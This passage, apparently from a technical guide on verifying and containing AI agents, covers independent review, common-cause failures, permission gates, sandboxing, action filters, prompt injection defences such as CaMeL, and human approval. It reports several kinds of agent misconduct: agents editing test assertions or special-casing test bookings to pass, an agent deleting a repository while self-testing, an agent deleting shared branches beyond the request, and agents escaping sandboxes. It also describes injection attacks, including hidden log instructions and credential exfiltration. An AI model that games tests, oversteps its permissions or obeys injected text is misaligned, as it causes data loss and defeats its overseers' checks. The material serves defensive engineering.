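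That is a failure rate of about 0.04%, and a program that fails at this rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. By the 3/*n* rule, passing 200 tests shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. The team could find the remaining errors because it had a reference program that supplied the right answer for every input, but the travel company has no such reference for refunds.

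An agent that writes tests for its own code may also leave out of the tests whatever it left out of the code. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe several such cases in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. When DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query faster, it checked that the new query returned the same results but missed the required running time. Kimi K2.7 Code had to fix the layout of a document using only permitted word substitutions. It confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked substitutions that broke the rules. Depending on the setup, the agents in this study ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files.

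An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. It might write a refund function that recognises the test bookings and returns the expected amounts, or delete a test that keeps failing. Shanmuganathan and colleagues report that their agents tried to modify the developers' assertions, which would have hidden the violations without fixing the code, but they don't say how often this happened. If the harness rewards only passing tests, an agent may edit a test because that is the shortest way to pass, without intending to deceive.

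Several measures make this harder. Shanmuganathan and colleagues let the agent read the whole project but write to only one directory, so it couldn't change the original code. The travel company could store some tests where the coding agent can't edit them and hide others from it entirely. Hidden tests lose their value if the agent gets detailed results after every attempt, since it can then adjust the code to pass them one by one.

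The company can also use mutation testing to check the tests themselves. Engineers plant small faults in working code, such as changing a minus sign to a plus, and count how many the test suite detects. This gives an estimate of how often the suite catches faults of that kind, but the agent's real errors may be subtler.

### Self-review and independent review

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding verification to a coding harness. They tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every task three times under each design. Without added verification, the models solved an average of 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks.

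The designs fall into four groups. Initial instructions tell the agent to test its work before it finishes. Reminders repeat this during the run, for example after each edit. Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish and make it check its work again. In independent review, a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, examines the work before the harness accepts it. This critic starts with an empty context and receives the task and the agent's changes. It can run its own checks but can't edit the work, so it sends its findings to the agent, which makes the repairs.

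| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost relative to no added verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gates (self-review) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times for gates that reject the work |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

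In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a COBOL program into Python, and its translation passed the checks the model had written. The critic then tried a transaction that made a balance negative. The Python code wrote a minus sign, but the original COBOL field could not store one, so the records no longer matched. The agent used that example to fix the error and passed the final grading.

Self-review sometimes did damage. When instructed to test its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script that the task required, so the agent failed, though it had passed the same task without the instruction. A booking agent that issued a second refund as a test would do more harm, so the harness should give any checking step read-only access or a copy of the data.

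The advantage of independent review is clearer in cost than in accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, the best independent-review design gained 9.5 points and the best self-review design gained 6.0. This 3.5-point difference could be chance, because the average gain over seven models has a standard error of roughly three points if runs are independent. On SWE-bench, the two gains were almost equal. Part of the cost advantage comes from the critic's low price, since Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than a quarter as much per token as Qwen3.7-Max.

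The study also can't show which aspect of independence helped, because the critic was a different model and also had a fresh context and the specific job of finding faults. A fresh copy of the agent's own model would have been a useful comparison, but the study used one critic model throughout.

Even the best review left most failures unfixed. On Terminal-Bench, it cut the share of failed tasks by about a fifth, from 44.9% to 35.4%, and the best result on SWE-bench was similar. In the formula *e*(1 − *c*), this means the catch rate *c* for whole tasks was only about 0.2, where both errors the critic missed and errors the agent couldn't repair count as uncaught. The team chose tasks with a range of difficulty, so the rate might be higher on easier work. Still, a company shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer gives a catch rate of 0.9.

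Reviewers also reject correct work. Suppose the booking agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 45 of those errors. If the reviewer also objects to 5% of the 950 correct refunds, it raises about 48 false alarms. An agent that changes its decision whenever the reviewer objects would then spoil about as many refunds as it fixed.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose the booking agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and a reviewing model misses 10% of errors in general. Then 5% × 10% = 0.5% of all refunds should be wrong and go uncaught, or five a day if the company handles a thousand. But the 10% may come from tests on a broad mix of errors rather than the ones this agent makes. If both models misread dates in the same way, the reviewer might miss 60% of this agent's errors. In that case,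 5% × 60% = 3% of refunds would be wrong and go uncaught, or 30 a day.

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in systems that run several separately written programs. In one such approach, N-version programming, a majority vote decides the result, in the hope that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested that hope with 27 programs written to one specification. The programmers came from two universities and didn't communicate, and each program ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

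Ron and colleagues repeated this experiment with 48 agent-written programs and the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. With independent failures, the average for groups of three would have been below one per million.

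*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which Pan and colleagues cite on agents failing together, measured the effect with language models. One agent passed its work to another, and fixed rules scored both. When both ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the first failed 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, which was 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

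Some of this overlap occurs because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But two copies of the model that never saw each other's work still both failed 83% to 85% of the tasks that either one failed, so that can't be the whole explanation. Hard tasks would produce some overlap between any two agents. Both agents were also doing the task, and a reviewer that only looks for faults may do better. The figures therefore don't measure a reviewer's miss rate directly, but they make a miss rate of 60% seem quite possible.

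Shared causes of failure also limit voting among agents. If three agents each err independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is 0.7% for *p* = 5%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared cause that accounts for a fraction γ of each agent's failures and makes all three err at once. If γ is one half, the shared cause alone makes the vote wrong 2.5% of the time, and the total error rate is 2.7%. Adding agents could reduce only the remaining 0.2 percentage points.

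The software that combines the votes can fail too, and adding agents doesn't reduce that risk. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official hazard codes from images of web pages about chemicals. The best model, GPT-5 mini, made no errors in 90 runs, while the majority vote made one. Voting did protect the system from the weakest model, which was wrong on 30 of its 70 harder runs. The researchers estimate that if the voting software failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model. The experiment covered only nine chemicals and three small or older models, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a general result.

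### Making a check more independent

Using a different model as the reviewer helps, but only a little. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it significantly weakened the statistical link between the agents' failures, but choosing a model from a different vendor brought no consistent further improvement. When the first agent failed, a second copy of the same model succeeded 8% of the time, and a model from another vendor succeeded 13% of the time. A smaller model from the same vendor succeeded only 3% of the time, because it failed so often overall. A company should therefore look for a reviewer that is both different from the first agent's model and good at the task.

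The review study by Zhang and colleagues is also inconclusive. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen models gained more from the Qwen critic than any other model, averaging 15 and 10 points across the four review designs. On SWE-bench, they gained only 1 and 4 points, while Kimi gained 17. Sharing a model family with the critic evidently wasn't the main influence on these results.

Different models can still fail in the same way if they work from the same specification. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and these failures occurred across models and programming languages. For example, if the refund policy doesn't specify whether a six-hour delay counts as a cancellation, two unrelated models may both judge that it doesn't. Rewriting the policy is the better remedy in that case.

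Giving the reviewer different information may help more than changing its model. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage which adds no relevant information only reprocesses the evidence it receives and may lose details. For example, if the lookup tool returns 04/05 and the reviewer sees only that, it has to guess whether the flight was in April or May, however capable it is. A weaker reviewer can find the error if it fetches the airline's record, which spells out the month. A deterministic tool can make the same comparison without a model, so it won't be prone to the same kinds of misreading. But if the coding agent wrote that tool from its own interpretation of the policy, the tool may contain the agent's mistake.

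A reviewer can also pick up an error from the agent's account of its work. Aria avoids this when it improves the style of finished proofs, because it gives the task to a separate agent that sees only the accepted proof. The evidence on how much context to withhold is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench, critics that saw the full record of the agent's run as well as its changes produced gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics that saw only the changes. Critics that saw only the changes did better on tasks with a visual result, and SWE-bench showed no clear pattern. The full record also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. When several reviewers check the same work, Pan and colleagues recommend keeping their judgments separate until they are combined, so that an early opinion doesn't influence the rest.

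None of these steps guarantees independence, so the company has to measure how many of this agent's errors the reviewer misses. At an error rate of 5%, the company would need about 2,000 refunds to collect 100 errors, and somebody would have to identify those errors without relying on the reviewer. If the reviewer missed 60 of the 100, the estimated miss rate would be 60%, give or take about ten percentage points.

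Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability for systems with several agents, using records of which agents succeed together and without assuming that they succeed or fail independently. In a test with four agents on the same model, all four succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. With data on single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed only 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41%.

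## Guardrails: permissions, isolation and filters

A reviewer can send a faulty refund function back for repair, but the travel company also needs guardrails that stop the agent before it does something a reviewer can't undo, such as deleting a database.

Suppose the company also has an operations agent that manages the servers that run its booking site. An engineer asks it to clean up the old test databases. The agent lists the databases, selects every one whose name contains "old" or "test", and issues one command to delete all 40 matches. Three of them hold live bookings. The table shows how permission rules, isolation and filters could each stop the command, and how each could fail.

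| Guardrail | How it could stop the bulk delete | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules limit the tools and targets an agent can reach | The agent's account has no right to delete production databases | Somebody registered the live databases as test databases |
| Isolation limits what the agent's code can touch | The code runs on a machine with no connection to production | The agent's job requires a connection to production |
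| Filters judge inputs, outputs or proposed actions | A model notices that the command goes well beyond the request | The model takes "clean up" as consent for all 40 deletions |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent built a pattern from the branch names on the shared server and deleted the matching branches there, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

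### Permission rules

The basic principle for permissions is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. This limits the blast radius, the most damage the agent could do. An operations agent that only diagnoses faults needs to read logs but not to delete databases. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (one that belongs to a program).

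Many rules, like the $500 refund limit, have to cover a call's arguments as well as which tool it uses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The architecture lets an operations agent change how many copies of a program are running, but not set the number to zero, which would switch the program off.

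People also write rules that are too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program. Allowing any Python program permits nearly everything, since the program can run almost any other command.

An agent that serves several people can give someone access they shouldn't have. A support worker who isn't allowed to delete databases might ask the operations agent to delete one for her. In Podala Narasimha's design, each request carries the identities of both the user and the agent, and the tool allows only actions that each of them has permission to take.

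Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, should be short-lived. If a stolen token lasts 15 minutes rather than a year, it soon becomes useless to the thief, even if the company never notices the theft. It's safer still to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. In the Kubernetes design, separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the calls, so the agent has no passwords to reveal.

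### Why the policy gate sits outside the agent

A policy gate is a guardrail outside the agent's process that uses fixed rules to permit or refuse each proposed action. A prompt can't enforce these rules, and the agent could change them if they were in a file its code can edit. Claude Code's filter has a rule against such edits. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and asks which rules would still hold.

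The agent in this design has no network connection to the Kubernetes API server, the program that carries out changes, so it has to send every request to a gateway. The gateway allows only the actions listed in its policy, so it would refuse the bulk delete. If somebody had misconfigured the gateway, the API server would still apply its own rule against deletions by agents. That rule works even if the caller has bypassed the gateway with a stolen token. The refusal message includes an instruction to open a pull request instead, which is a proposed change that a person reviews.

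The design sets permissions by action type and environment. Engineers test changes in development, rehearse them in staging, and serve customers from production.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (open a pull request or do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
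| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | A person approves |
| Destroy (delete) | A person approves | A person approves | Refused |

This matrix lets the company automate most of the agent's work while blocking deletions in production. This protection depends on correct environment labels, because a live database labelled "development" could be deleted after a single hurried approval.

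The example policies printed with the matrix don't fully match it. The gateway policy blocks restarting or scaling programs in development, where the matrix allows both automatically. The API server's rule blocks deletions everywhere, while the matrix allows them outside production with a person's approval. In these cases the policies are stricter than the matrix, but the API server's rule also has gaps. It covers only accounts in the agents' own part of the system, while the tool servers that make the calls have accounts in another part. It also protects two kinds of running program but not the disks that hold their data.

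Podala Narasimha describes the policies as illustrations, says elsewhere that the rules should also cover the tool servers, and lists inconsistency between policies as a remaining risk. The mismatches show how easily policies can become inconsistent. The company would need to test its policies by sending forbidden requests through every route. The paper is a design study and doesn't measure how often the guardrails stop an attack or how much they slow the agent down.

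### Isolation

A gate checks requests to tools, but many agents also write and run their own code, which can do whatever the machine allows. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running such code. The simplest type, a container, shares the operating system's core (the kernel) with other programs, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it gives stronger separation, but it takes longer to start.

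Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company decides how strongly to isolate an agent based on how well its users can judge the agent's actions. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can tell what a command would do, so it uses a light sandbox and asks them about exceptions. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine because its users often can't tell. Users choose which folders Cowork can see, and it can open a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deleting. That mode would prevent bulk deletion, though an agent with write access can presumably still overwrite files.

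Sandboxes also need to control the network. Default-deny networking blocks every connection except those on an approved list. In the Kubernetes design, the agent can reach only the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network isolation depend on each other, because an agent without network limits could send out any secret it can read, and one without file limits could change system files to escape the sandbox and then reach the network. With both in place, Claude Code could run more commands without asking, and permission requests fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

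A list of approved addresses can still let data out. An outside researcher reported a case in which instructions in a malicious file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that service to run, so its address was on the list. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. Approving an address approves everything that anyone can do there, so the company now thinks of each entry as granting capabilities. It also notes that a filter its own engineers wrote failed, while the widely used isolation software held.

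Isolation also has drawbacks. Corporate security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so security teams had to rely on logs exported afterwards. Sandboxes can also fail. In 2026 evaluations, agents got past their containment. If the operations agent's job is to maintain production databases, the company has to connect it to them, and the sandbox then can't block harmful deletions without also blocking legitimate ones.

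### Filters and the base-rate problem

A filter can check actions that the rules allow. Deleting test databases may be part of the operations agent's job, so recognizing that this deletion goes too far requires comparing it with the engineer's request. But filters make mistakes, and when harmful actions are rare, most of their alarms are false.

When harmful actions are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if the filter seems accurate. In a hypothetical example, an agent performs 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful actions, missing 10, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. If only 10 actions were harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

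Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a filter replaces most requests for human approval. The filter skips edits inside the project folder, which users can usually undo, and actions that only read data. A model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published tests) checks all other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action at more length and decides whether to block it.

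The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. The table applies these rates to the invented workload, because Anthropic doesn't say how often harmful actions occur in real use.

| Filter | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter | 90 | 999 | 8% |
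| Auto mode, first stage only | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The deletion of 40 databases would test the filter's ability to tell what the user has agreed to.

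Newer figures vary widely with the test. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attack the filter. After Anthropic improved the filter, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also missed fewer attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

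*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's secondhand account of a separate stress test, gives a miss rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous requests. Many of the misses were file edits that auto mode allows without consulting the filter. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a clearly dangerous command is much easier to judge than an ambiguous one. The travel company can't assume any of the published rates apply to its own agent.

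### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that inserts the attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in a web page, file or message that the agent will open during its task. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a log entry containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to switch off a shop's checkout service. The model receives its owner's instructions and the log as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish which parts it should obey.

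Filters are a weaker defence against attackers than against ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. If an agent reads thousands of messages from the public, some attacks may succeed even when the success rate per message is low.

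Auto mode's filter sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden there can't reach it. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to wrongly approve an action. But this means the filter lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the filter can't determine whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious text.

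In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Even with auto mode's protections switched off, only 0.09% succeeded. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence about the filter. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so by the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the success rate in auto mode is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how similar the repeats were.

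Some attacks show no sign that a filter can detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in a prompt that included a request to send out secret credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's filters are meant to detect actions that go against the user's wishes, but this request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the connection.

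### Limiting an agent that has read untrusted text

If nobody can reliably detect hidden instructions, engineers can instead limit what an agent is able to do after reading them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties and says that an agent shouldn't have more than two of them in a session without supervision:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
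- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read the attacker's instructions, access the data and send it out.

The booking agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, opens their records and pays refunds. Under Meta's rule, it can't pay refunds without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A gate that allows refunds only to the original card, and only for flights the airline lists as cancelled, might qualify. In Meta's example, a travel assistant asks a person to confirm every reservation and payment.

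The rule reduces the worst consequences of prompt injection but not other risks, as Meta acknowledges. With only the last two properties, the operations agent could still misunderstand a request and delete the 40 databases without reading any hostile text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, offers a stricter separation. It divides the work between two models and a program called an interpreter, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. If an engineer asked for a summary of today's error logs by email, it would work like this:

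1. A planning model sees the request and the tool descriptions but not the logs. It writes a short program that fetches the logs, has them summarised and emails the result to the engineer.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the logs and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels before it sends the email.

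An instruction hidden in the logs can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a deletion step to the program, because the planning model never receives the instruction.

However, the planning model has to write the whole program without seeing any data. It can't change its approach when something unexpected turns up, and it has to know the format of each tool's reply in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting drop in performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 tasks without attacks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

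They measured the benefit on a second benchmark with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL only reduced the number of completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, and a company has to decide whether that advantage is worth failing perhaps one more task in eight.

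In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. The researchers closed this gap by making agents pass such text through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. No attacks succeeded after that, and the average success rate on the ordinary tasks fell by another 3.2 points. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

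*INFUSE* (2026), a separate benchmark, found much less benefit. It adapted two permission systems, CaMeL and Progent, to agents that work through command lines, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the agents' useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two systems. A command line may be a hard case for such designs because a single tool can do almost anything.

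### When layers multiply protection

If a filter misses 17% of dangerous actions and a permission rule fails to cover 5%, only 0.85% get past both, provided there are no common-cause failures. But a misleading name, such as "test-old" for a live database, may cause both to fail.

The Kubernetes design repeats some rules at the gateway and the API server. This protects against a fault in one of them or requests that bypass the gateway, but not against an error in a list of production systems that both rely on. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each layer by switching off the ones above it and checking that it can stop the harmful action on its own. The company could run that test in staging with a copy of its databases.

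When either of two filters can block an action, fewer harmful actions get through, but false alarms add up. Requiring both to flag an action before it is blocked reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Auto mode's two stages work this way. The second stage allowed about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic accepted those extra misses because false alarms add up over a long task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that performs 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. At 8.5%, it would be wrongly blocked about 17 times. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer method, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt. This also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts, so auto mode stops and brings in a person after three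 blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Models can refuse too much even without an external filter. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a benchmark built around attacks.

People also switch off guardrails that get in their way. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, a guardrail that catches 90% of them when it runs, but runs in only three quarters of sessions, catches about 68% overall. A less strict guardrail that catches 80% and is always on would stop more.

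## Human approval and review

When fixed rules and filters can't settle whether an agent should go ahead, the harness can send the decision to a person. At the travel company, a supervisor approves refunds above $500, and a programmer reads the coding agent's changes before they reach customers. Like other checks, human reviewers miss some errors and raise some false alarms. They can also judge only a limited number of cases an hour, they have to be paid, and waiting for them delays the work.

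### Four forms of oversight

A person can step in before an action, during a run, after it or days later, and the timing determines which errors they can still prevent.

| Form | What it can still prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A wrong refund, if the request shows that something is wrong | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | The rest of a series of wrong refunds | The refunds already paid |
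| Review of finished work | A faulty refund function reaching customers | Damage the agent did while working, such as deleting a file |
| Audit of a sample | Repeats of an error that the auditors find | The errors in the sample, and rare errors outside it |

Approvers usually see only one step, which weakens a check that seems the safest because no money has moved yet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

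Audits take little reviewer time but are slow to find a fault. If auditors check a random 5% of refunds and recognise every error they see, a fault would have to cause 14 wrong refunds before they had an even chance of seeing one, and 59 before the chance reached 95%.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that asking for fewer approvals shifts the work of checking to before and after the task, because somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and afterwards validate the result and repair any damage. People may also prefer to do some of the checking during the task. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's progress during a task to confirming only at the end.

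### Why approval weakens with volume

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the underlying problem for people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, yet the unusual situations in which they must take over demand more skill than routine work.

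In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments and concluded that people tend to miss an automated system's failures when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A supervisor who approves refunds between phone calls is in much the same position.

For approval prompts, habituation adds to the problem. After seeing hundreds of similar requests, the supervisor may click "approve" without reading. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010) in which people gave little thought to accepting consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones. Trust has a similar effect. If the last 200 refunds were correct, the supervisor can reasonably expect the next one to be correct, but this won't help her find the exception. And if she no longer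 calculates refunds herself, she may forget the fare rules she needs to judge them. There is some evidence of this last effect with agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents initially completed more of their tasks but understood the code less well.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and says that people stop paying close attention as prompts accumulate. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would accept 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were harmful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions doesn't show whether a user considered a request before approving it.

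*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few cases involved both). The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

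### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

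Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interpretation is plausible, but the study doesn't show how many errors either strategy caught. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

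The company also analysed 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although complex work is harder to check afterwards. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action.

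### Review at a company that doubled its output

Agents can also overwhelm the people who review finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and records of AI use.

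The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. People still approved about half without comment. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, so nearly all the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

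But the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is a poor measure of how many errors the reviewers caught. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect, a review with comments catches half of those defects, and developers eventually revert one in ten of the defective changes that get through. If the share of changes reviewed with comments falls from 39% to 21%, the revert rate rises only from 0.40% to 0.45%, a difference that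 ordinary variation could easily hide.

The result has several other possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human review may never have caught many defects. Some defects may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a growing volume of changes can dilute the revert rate. They also studied only one company, with unusually generous AI budgets.

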